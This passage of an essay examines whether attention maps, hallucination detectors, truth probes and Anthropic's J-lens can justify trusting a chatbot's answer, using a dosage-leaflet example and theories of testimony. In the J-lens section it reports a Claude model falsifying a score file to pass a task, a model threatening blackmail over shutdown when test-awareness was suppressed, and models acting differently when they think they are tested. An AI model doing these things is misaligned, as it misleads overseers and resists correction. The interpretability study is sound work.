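where H is the entropy of the weights, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The result is 0 when every token gets the same weight and log T when one token gets everything. With four tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a divergence of about 1.22, out of a maximum of 1.39. A classifier then combines the heads' average divergences over the answer. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, its AUROC was about 0.84 for trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 for questions that require combining facts, and anywhere from 0.77 to 0.95 for school arithmetic, depending on the model.

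It is unclear what the measure detects. Van Dijk suggests that a model without relevant knowledge may scatter its attention, but also that a model may hallucinate by attending too narrowly to misleading tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but they predict opposite attention patterns. In the data, extreme concentration was more common in wrong answers. Removing the 50 heads that mattered most to the classifier slightly raised its AUROC on trivia, from 0.858 to 0.872, so the signal is spread over many heads. Van Dijk warns against treating the classifier as an explanation of how the model represents uncertainty.

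Attention also gave some signal of error before the model had written anything. On trivia, attention within the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. The detector may therefore be partly measuring how hard the question is. A detector could score well by recognising hard questions and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A user who already knew that her question was unusual would learn less from such a detector than its AUROC suggests.

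In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) calculated the average entropy of the attention weights in each layer and how much it varied between layers. They tested this on mathematics problems with two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A classifier using attention features had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for one using output probabilities. The largest gain, 0.076, came from only 254 problems. The significance tests used repeated splits of the same small samples, which probably makes the gains look more certain than they are. More and Pawar acknowledge the narrow range of models and tasks, and they recommend using attention alongside output measures because the two together performed best.

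### New tasks and new models

Most of these results come from testing a classifier on new examples of the task it was trained on, with the same model. Someone who builds a detector for a public chatbot can't know in advance what people will ask. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Lookback Lens on Llama-3.1 8B across ten datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance, it averaged 0.495 when trained on the same dataset it was tested on, compared with 0.432 for RAUQ. When it was trained only on the other datasets, its average fell to 0.166. RAUQ needs no training, so its score didn't change. Vazhentsev and colleagues developed RAUQ, a competing method, but the original Lookback Lens results also suggest that Lookback Lens does worse on tasks it wasn't trained on.

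Transferring a classifier to a new model is harder still. Chuang and colleagues transferred theirs from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to the 13-billion-parameter version by fitting a formula that predicted the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On marked spans in a new task, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.735 to 0.782, compared with about 0.84 for a classifier trained on the larger model.

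Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) show in *LEMON* why a classifier can't simply be moved from one model to another. They ran Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, over the same hallucinated token and compared the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions. The correlation was 0.04, or practically none. For example, the ratio at head 13 of layer 30 was close to its maximum in one model and close to zero in the other. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If a programmer reordered them along with their parameters, the model's output would stay the same, so nothing in training makes head 13 do the same job in two models.

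Their detector, also called LEMON, is a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of the attention heads within a layer. It treats the text as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. It also uses the probability that the language model gave to each token it wrote, so it doesn't rely on attention alone. The researchers trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The task was to find unsupported words in summaries and answers based on supplied text.

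On these unfamiliar models, LEMON's average AUROC was 0.694. Token probabilities alone scored 0.598, and Lookback Lens scored 0.515, barely better than guessing. LEMON scored 0.656 without token probabilities and 0.645 without attention, so the two were about equally informative, and each added something to the other. This is the best evidence so far that different models share some attention patterns that accompany errors. But at an AUROC of 0.694, LEMON still misranks about three in ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect output.

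### Supported and true

A statement is supported if the supplied text backs it up, and true if it matches the facts. Suppose the leaflet misprinted the limit as eight tablets instead of six. The answer "1,600 mg" would then be supported but false. If the model instead recalled "1,200 mg" from training, that answer would be true but unsupported. Researchers call both false and unsupported statements hallucinations, so two hallucination detectors may detect different things.

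Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give the example of a model that reads "Google was founded in 2001" and answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it contradicts the text the model was supposed to use. They call this an intrinsic hallucination, and call failures of knowledge the model should have gained in training extrinsic. Methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree were effective for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones. One likely reason is that a model that misreads a text may misread it the same way every time, so its answers agree. Averaging attention over the supplied text was better suited to intrinsic hallucinations.

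The detectors described above were built and tested with different definitions of error:

| Work | What counted as an error | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | A detail the supplied text does not support | GPT-4o |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | A summary that departs from its article, a wrong answer, or a poor translation | Scoring models, or a check against the correct answer |
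| Binkowski and colleagues | An answer that differs from the reference answer | GPT-4.1, or a program for arithmetic |
| van Dijk | An answer that differs from the reference answer | Text matching |
| More and Pawar | A wrong final answer to a mathematics problem | A program |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | An unsupported detail, or a false one when the model answered from memory | Existing labels, or the model Qwen2.5-32B |

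A detector of unsupported statements can at best give the user reason to think that the leaflet contains the answer. Whether the answer is true then depends on the manufacturer. The difference between a supported answer and a true one hardly matters with an official leaflet, but if the chatbot had drawn on an anonymous web page, a well-supported answer could easily be false.

A detector of false statements would be more useful to her, but attention weights contain no independent information about medicine. At most, they can show signs that the model is uncertain. A model that has learned a popular error thoroughly in training may show no such signs, which would explain why so many of the answers that RAUQ rated least uncertain were common misbeliefs.

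The two kinds of failure may still share some signs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the versions of LEMON they had trained on unsupported details to detect false statements by models answering general questions from memory. The average AUROC over ten tests was about 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Each test had only 53 to 100 examples, and results for single models ranged from 0.55 to 0.80, so the evidence is promising but not yet firm.

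### Labels made by other models

Several of these projects used another language model to decide which statements were wrong. If GPT-4o misses a certain kind of error, a detector trained on its labels will learn to miss it too, and the test will count the miss as correct. The check by Chuang and colleagues is reassuring, but it covered only summaries, and with 70 examples the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 90%. In the LEMON experiments, Qwen2.5-32B labelled answers for the models that had no existing labels. Two of the test models were smaller versions of Qwen2.5, and models in the same family may share blind spots.

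An experiment that treats GPT-4o's verdicts as the right answers can't show that a detector is better than asking GPT-4o to compare the answer with the document, because GPT-4o would get a perfect score. Labeling answers by text matching avoids the dependence on another model's judgment, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. The main advantage of an attention-based detector is speed. RAUQ adds less than 1% to the time a model takes to answer and LEMON adds 6% to 8%, whereas methods that generate several answers add 400% or more.

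### Simpler measures

There is no need to inspect attention if perplexity detects errors equally well. RAUQ beat perplexity by an average of 0.006 in AUROC, and the dispersion measure beat output probabilities by 0.009 on school arithmetic. van Dijk reports a much larger lead over perplexity, 0.78 against 0.55 on questions that combine facts, but takes the perplexity figure from another paper, so the examples and labels may not match. Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe only with other attention-based detectors. LEMON beat raw token probabilities by almost 0.10, but about half of that lead remained when its network was given the probabilities without attention. On this evidence, attention probably adds a few hundredths to a good measure based on the output. RAUQ did almost as well when Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced its attention weights with scores from a gradient method, which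 suggests that it doesn't depend on attention weights in particular.

A program can also detect unsupported statements by comparing the answer with the document, without looking inside the model. Chuang and colleagues used one to choose among continuations, and it raised the share of correct XSum summaries to 59.0%, about the same as Lookback Lens. But it was trained on 731,000 labelled examples, compared with 1,000 for Lookback Lens.

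### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest was Llama-3.1 70B, on which RAUQ did better than perplexity on questions and matched it on summaries, but was less accurate on questions than several methods that generate multiple answers. Attention also seems to contribute less in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the token probability with a measure based on the entropy of the model's predictions and set α to 0.9, which gives the attention term a coefficient of only 0.1. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, this version performed about as well as entropy alone, slightly better on questions and slightly worse on translation.

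The leading commercial systems are more capable than any of these models, and many search for documents and reason at length before answering. Their developers could measure attention during that process, but outside researchers can't, because the companies don't release the weights. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be the confident kind that RAUQ missed on TruthfulQA, and only the companies can currently check this. If a commercial chatbot displayed an attention-based reliability score beside "1,200 mg", the user would have to rely on the company's claim about how often answers with that score were right.

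## Reading truth or belief from hidden states

Attention weights control how information moves between tokens, but the information itself is in the hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. If those numbers reliably separated true statements from false ones, someone could compare them with what the chatbot wrote. For example, if the hidden states indicated that six tablets was the correct limit but the chatbot answered "1,600 mg", the user would have a reason to doubt the answer, even if the attention map looked sensible.

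### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that takes hidden states as its input. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements whose truth she knows, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". She runs the language model over each statement and records a hidden state, for example the one at the last token in a chosen layer. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

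P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which Lookback Lens also uses to produce a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the result is high for true statements and low for false ones. Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and training gave w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. A statement with the hidden state (2, 0.5) would score 0.82, and one with (0.5, 1) would score 0.22. Researchers call the direction of w a truth direction if true statements generally lie further along it than false ones.

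The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of its training. The probe never receives the words themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

A probe's high accuracy suggests that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as a general problem for probing, which relies on what a pattern of activity correlates with rather than on its later effects in the system. Researchers can get evidence that a model uses the information by changing its hidden states. One of Chalmers's examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could identify from its hidden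 states which squares held black tiles. When researchers replaced the pattern for a black tile on one square with the one for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

### Control tasks

A probe's success can mislead in another way, because the probe itself learns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). At the time, researchers often trained probes to label the words of a sentence with their parts of speech, and took high accuracy as evidence that the language model represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang designed a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. "Tablet" might always belong to category 7 and "daily" to category 12. The language model could not have learned these categories, since Hewitt and Liang had made them up. A probe could get them right only by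 memorising which label went with which word, using the hidden state merely to recognise the word. They proposed judging probes by

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity, the gap between the two scores, of 7 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks tended to have low selectivity. Simple linear probes did about as well on the real task and much worse on the random one, so their accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the language model.

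Truth probes have less opportunity to memorise, because each test statement is new. But they can still learn some property other than truth that happens to separate the true statements from the false ones in the training set.

### Truth probes and negation

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). The probes were highly accurate on their datasets, and the researchers described the project as extracting the model's internal belief.

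Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The limit is six tablets" and "The limit is not six tablets". If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance, so in principle it could reveal what a model represents about questions that experts can't settle. Its weakness is that properties other than truth can also hold for a statement exactly when they don't hold for its negation.

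Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. Burns's method was also fragile when the wording changed. A probe that can't handle "not" would be useless for medicine leaflets, which are full of sentences such as "Do not take more than six tablets".

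Adding negations to the training set is easy, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that other properties that coincide with truth are harder to rule out. A probe has to be trained on settled claims, and among these, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by the scientific community. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth would pass every test on settled claims but could go wrong on disputed ones, where users most need help.

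Later work has addressed some of these problems. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), built more careful datasets and found directions in the hidden states of sufficiently large models that clearly separate true statements from false ones. Shifting hidden states along these directions made models treat false statements as true and vice versa. But the directions sometimes differed between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this in *Truth is Universal* by proposing two directions, a general one for truth and another whose sign flips when the sentence is negated.

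An invented example shows how two such directions could defeat a simple probe. Let the first number in each pair be the position along the general direction and the second the position along the one that flips:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favor either number, so the probe may simply add them. Affirmative statements then score 2 or −2, which separates true from false perfectly, but every negated statement scores 0, which leaves the probe at chance. If the probe happened to put more weight on the second number, it would get every negated statement wrong.

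Recent evidence on how far such probes generalise is mixed. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) cites Bao and colleagues' *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) as a sign that many of the early problems can be overcome. But Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) found that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset failed on others, and concluded that a model encodes truthfulness in several ways, none of them universal. This second result is more worrying for someone who wants to check a chatbot's answers, because it concerns mistakes that models made themselves.

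### Predicting errors before the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested probes that read only the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every training question ten times, and they trained the probes to predict the share of wrong answers. A question that the model got wrong three times out of ten had a target of 0.3. A single answer would have given a target of 0 or 1, which doesn't show how often the model gets the question wrong.

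Their best detector has the confusing name "attention probe". It does not read the language model's attention weights. Instead, it multiplies a learned query vector of its own by the hidden state at each prompt token and turns the results into weights with softmax. It then averages the hidden states with these weights and passes the result to a logistic classifier. The weights show which hidden states help to predict an error, but not which words the language model relied on. The average AUROCs over the five models were:

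| Detector | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report of its confidence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe, before the answer | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, before the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe, after the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The hidden states thus predicted errors much better than the models' stated confidence did. The advantage was smaller on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts. For one model there, question length predicted errors slightly better than the attention probe did (0.595 against 0.588).

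Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every model and dataset, so their results don't show whether a probe would work on new tasks. A score calculated before the model answers, like van Dijk's measure of attention within the question, can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. But it could show the user that the model often fails on questions like hers, which is a good reason to look the answer up.

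### Four standards for a belief

A detector can flag likely errors without a theory of belief. But to check whether a chatbot's answer departs from what it believes, we must first find something in the model that counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for this, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Beliefs are worth attributing to a model because true ones would help explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume this about monetary policy.

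The readings should also be coherent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite reading from its own negation. The method should work for combinations of statements too. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Coherence alone proves little, because fiction can be coherent too.

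Uniformity means that the same way of reading hidden states works across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on geography would give no guidance about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model could in principle track the truth differently in every domain, and then nobody would know where to look on a new topic. They regard the differing directions Marks and Tegmark found as weak evidence against uniformity in current models.

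Finally, the model must use the representation as one would use a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation this way. Such tests are hard to devise in general, because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. For example, true beliefs help both honest speakers and deceivers achieve their goals, but lead them to say different things.

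Uniformity probably matters most for the user with the leaflet, since nobody will have trained a probe on her question. The accuracy standard is also a problem for her. Because researchers score a truth probe against the facts, they would penalize a probe that correctly read the model's mistaken belief about a medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore start with cases where the model should be right and leave systematically false beliefs for later, though the user's safety depends on those harder cases.

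### Measures of confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three common ways of measuring a model's credences from its output and doubt all of them.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence in a claim is to ask how confident it is. But a model's reply is a random draw from several possible replies, so a report of 75% is only one of the figures it might have given. A researcher can instead ask the same question 100 times and count how often each answer appears. Those frequencies depend on a setting called temperature, which the user or developer chooses. The model divides each token's score by the temperature T before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "1,200" with a score of 2 and "800" with a score of 1. The probability of "1,200"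 is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. Restricting the draw to the most likely tokens can also make the answers look more consistent. Keeling and Street accept that a researcher can avoid both distortions by using the temperature from training and drawing from every token, but they object that nobody has explained why a model's credences would show up in these frequencies.

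The remaining method reads the model's token probabilities directly, such as the probability of "True" after a statement. But a credence concerns a proposition, not a token. In this case, "1,200 mg" and "six tablets" state the same limit, so a model certain of the limit might still split its probability between them.

Keeling and Street are cautious about probes too. A probe's success shows that hidden states contain information about truth, but those states may not be beliefs. In principle, a probe could succeed because the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. That seems far-fetched, but high accuracy alone doesn't rule it out.

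A signal that helps detect a chatbot's errors can be useful even if it doesn't measure how strongly the chatbot believes a claim. But we need to know what the chatbot believes before we can accuse it of saying something it doesn't believe.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something true or false, such as that the limit is six tablets, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing or wanting it. Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to identify the proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know the proposition, we still need to know whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or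 a supposition.

The ideal would be what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. An extended log would also record the reasons for each judgment. Such a log would come much closer than a heatmap to explaining why the chatbot answered "1,200 mg".

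Current methods are far from achieving what Chalmers proposes. An ordinary probe tests only propositions that a researcher has chosen in advance, and she needs to know the facts to train it. Feng and colleagues (2024) got somewhat further by training separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together, these probes could produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only within a small artificial world. It is also unclear whether probes can extend from beliefs to goals. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows these attitudes to be "generalized" ones that even a thermostat could have. He expects the project to take decades.

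Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify a model's attitudes by looking inside it unless they also study its behaviour. Their main argument uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide what she does, and both have to be fairly coherent. But her belief depends on the evidence and stays the same when she goes home, while her acceptance depends on what is at stake in her work. An observer therefore has to see how she behaves in different settings to tell the two apart.

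A chatbot with an uploaded leaflet might well be in the lawyer's position. If the leaflet misprinted the limit as eight tablets, the chatbot might treat eight as correct throughout the conversation but still answer six when asked without the leaflet. A probe that classified "eight tablets" as true during the conversation wouldn't show whether the chatbot believed it or was only treating it as correct for that conversation.

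Friedman and Duede recommend testing models across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and earlier context. They cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that models' stated opinions and behaviour shifted after the models had debated a topic or read about it. The researchers showed this without examining the models' internals. The argument is convincing against reading beliefs from a probe alone. It is less convincing as a reason to give behaviour priority, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede mention this problem but leave open how to design tests that avoid it.

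### The J-lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that addresses some of these difficulties. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a hidden state of the company's model Claude into a ranked list of words that the state makes Claude more likely to write later, even if it never writes them.

The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the calculation. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in a hidden state would alter the final layer's hidden states at the same position and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

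J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ estimates the state's typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one particular text. The method doesn't train a probe on labelled examples, so there is no risk of a probe memorising the labels, but people still have to interpret the words.

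Anthropic tested whether Claude uses the patterns that the J-lens finds, which it calls the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens partway through, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These experiments are much better evidence that the model uses a pattern than a probe's accuracy is, and the France example also shows that the model uses the same representation to answer several kinds of question.

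In an audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens. At the sentence where it decided on the edit, "realistic" appeared, which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that the model meant the data to look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on knowing what the model was doing at the time. A single word names a concept but doesn't state a claim, so "manipulation" on its own could equally come from a model that had noticed someone else's tampering.

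An experiment on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested the effect of such words more directly. The model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never blackmailed him, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns related to being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour is needed to interpret what goes on inside a model, but here behaviour alone was a poor guide to what the model would do if it took the situation to be real.

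The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. More importantly, when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude could still find facts in passages about as well as before, although its multi-step reasoning collapsed. A chatbot might therefore copy a dosage from the leaflet without leaving any relevant trace in the J-lens, so the absence of alarming words would be little reassurance. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration for open models, but outsiders can't run the lens on Claude itself.

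### Insincerity and error

These methods could help the user most by revealing a gap between what a model represents and what it says. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains why this gap matters. Lying is usually defined as stating something false that one does not believe, and deceiving someone requires intending to give them a false belief. A speaker who makes an honest mistake does neither, so people who hope to detect lies from inside a model look for outputs that don't match its beliefs.

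Bernard Williams's argument that a machine can't be insincere assumed that its output could differ from its inner state only if it broke down. The recent findings cast doubt on that assumption. Anthropic reports that another of its methods, which produces written explanations of a model's internal states, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested more often than it said so. Whether or not "believed" is the right word, a model that was working normally seems to have represented something that it left out of its replies.

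In one medical example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose without seeming to realise the danger, and "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the J-lens readout while Claude was still reading the message. If a chatbot in that state went on to write that the dose was fine, the readout would give the user a strong reason to doubt its answer. An attention map would probably not have revealed the conflict, since the chatbot could have attended to the right words whether or not there was one.

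A chatbot may have a legitimate reason to write something that differs from what it represents as true. It may write "eight tablets" while representing six as the true limit because it is accurately summarising a misprinted leaflet, or it may give bad advice because a novelist asked for a character who does. Anthropic found that "fictional" and "disclaimer" appeared when Claude played a role. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check what the chatbot was doing before concluding that it lied.

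A belief probe can't catch sincere errors. If the chatbot has misread the leaflet and both represents and writes 1,600 mg, even a perfect probe would find that its answer matches its internal representation. A clean result should therefore reassure the user more when a larger share of the chatbot's errors are insincere. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong, and a perfect detector flags every insincere error and nothing else. If one of the ten errors is insincere, 90 of the 99 remaining answers are true, or about 91%, only slightly above the original 90%. If nine are insincere, 90 of the 91 remaining answers are true, or about 99%.

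Nobody has good figures for this share in ordinary use, but when the question is about a leaflet, most errors are probably misreadings, gaps in knowledge or slips in arithmetic. A probe for belief can miss these, just as a flawless lie detector can pass a witness who misremembers the colour of a car. A probe for truth could catch some of them, for instance if an early layer held the right limit and a later step lost it, but it couldn't catch an error that was consistent across everything the model had learned.

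## Whether inspection supplies the reasons reductionism demands

Attention patterns and hidden states both contain some information about when a model is wrong. A reductionist needs to know whether this information can give someone reading the model's answer a reason to believe that answer. Reductionists agree that such a reason must not ultimately rest on more testimony, but they disagree about whether it has to concern testimony in general or only the particular speaker.

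### Global and local reductionism

According to global reductionism, a hearer is justified in accepting a report only if she has reasons, not based on testimony, to believe that testimony is generally reliable. She can then infer that a report is probably right because she remembers that people have mostly turned out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three objections. First, if she checks Alice's reports by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, she will either come back to Alice or never finish. Second, she lacks the time to confirm for herself much of what people have told her about history or medicine. Third, a general rate of reliability may mean little, since people are usually right about which music they like and less often right about politics. Likewise, if a chatbot were right about 99% of capital cities and 60% of drug interactions, its average accuracy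 would not help someone asking about either.

According to local reductionism, a hearer needs reasons, not based on testimony, to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, claims that a hearer can sometimes have, or get, enough independent evidence for this. Her opponents argue that people plainly do learn from testimony, that hearers generally can't confirm a speaker's trustworthiness independently, and that there must therefore be a presumptive right to trust. Fricker rejects the second premise. She agrees that the global project is hopeless, because children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But she thinks nobody needs it, since the grounds for trusting a speaker usually concern the speaker's character, circumstances and subject.

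Critics say that local reductionism sets too high a standard for justified belief. Three-year-olds can't have checked their parents' record, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. Fricker later exempted young children, and Tim Kenyon argues that the setting can supply evidence even when the hearer knows little about the speaker. A third objection, that people are bad at noticing when a speaker is wrong or lying, matters more for heatmaps.

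### Fricker's monitoring demand

Fricker defines trustworthiness for a single utterance. The speaker must be sincere, meaning that she believes what she knowingly asserts, and competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. Someone who is generally unreliable can still meet this standard for one remark, such as a report of what he had for breakfast.

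A hearer must always assess the speaker for these two qualities, but she doesn't have to investigate everyone she talks to. Fricker asks the hearer to monitor the speaker, which means being disposed so that "if there were signs of untrustworthiness, she would register them" and respond appropriately. Much of this happens unconsciously, and the hearer may be unable to say which cue made her suspicious. But she must be able to defend her judgement, if only by saying that she knows she can tell about this kind of thing.

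In this assessment, a hearer may assume by default that a speaker is sincere, unless she notices signs of deception. She may also assume competence on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or familiar objects in front of them. For other subjects, which surely include a drug's maximum dose, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The defaults also rest on what everyone knows about people, which is a poor basis for assumptions about chatbots.

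An attention map would have to provide evidence about the model's competence. Help would be most useful here because, Fricker thinks, honest mistakes are harder to detect than lies, which often show in a speaker's manner. But inspecting a map counts as monitoring only if the map would look different when the answer was bad and the user would notice the difference.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies Fricker's account to chatbots and concludes that even a sincere and competent one could not earn an ordinary hearer's trust. On Fricker's account, a hearer judges a speaker by explaining why she said what she did. If a friend reports a flying saucer, the hearer wonders whether she is joking, deceived or right. DuVall argues that this method fails with a language model, which has no evident motive to lie or be honest, no tone of voice or body language, and produces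 an answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The last point is too strong, since chatbots sometimes decline to answer or express doubt. The rest of the argument leaves a gap that inspection might fill, because a faithful account of how the model reached "1,200 mg" would be the kind of explanation Fricker wants. DuVall notes that Fricker has since denied that AI systems can be testifiers, so Fricker might not accept this extension of her theory.

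Fricker also separates evidence about the speaker from evidence about the fact. A user who checks the dosage line herself no longer needs the chatbot's word, but her check adds to the chatbot's track record, which she can use later, when she doesn't check.

### From the right line to a true answer

The argument from the attention map depends on the map being faithful, but also on the assumptions that an answer based on suitable material is more likely to be true (step 2) and that the user can tell from the map whether the material was suitable (step 3).

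Step 2 is true of most sources, but the support it gives can be modest, because the chatbot may misread the right line and the line may be false. Suppose the map proved that the chatbot had used the right line. If the chatbot reads such lines correctly 95% of the time and 98% of them are accurate, its answer is about 93% likely to be true (0.95 × 0.98), ignoring the rare case where a misreading cancels an error in the line. The map could not identify the 7% of answers that are false, because they would come from the right line too.

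Improving the model can make this worse. An early version might make many mistakes by attending to the wrong text, so a bright dosage line on the map would separate good answers from bad ones fairly well. If the next version always attended to the right line and only sometimes misread it, the chatbot would be more accurate, but its map would no longer help users decide which answers to believe.

For step 3, the user has to judge whether the highlighted text is reliable as well as relevant. She believes a leaflet is accurate because of what she knows about manufacturers and regulators, and she learned most of that from other people. A strict reductionist would want independent reasons to trust those people too.

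### How much a signal raises the probability

The user may not need an explanation if the pattern is a good enough error signal. Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for calculating its effect:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × (rate among true answers / rate among false answers)

Suppose the chatbot is right 70% of the time, so the odds that an answer is true are 7 to 3. Suppose also that a good pattern appears with 80% of its true answers and 30% of its false ones. When a good pattern appears, the odds that the answer is true are 7/3 times 80/30, which is 56 to 9, or a probability of about 86%. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented rates.

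| Chatbot's accuracy | Pattern among true answers | Pattern among false answers | Chance of truth with the pattern | Chance of truth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 30% | 86% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% | 45% | 76% | 63% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 80% | 30% | 98% | 84% |

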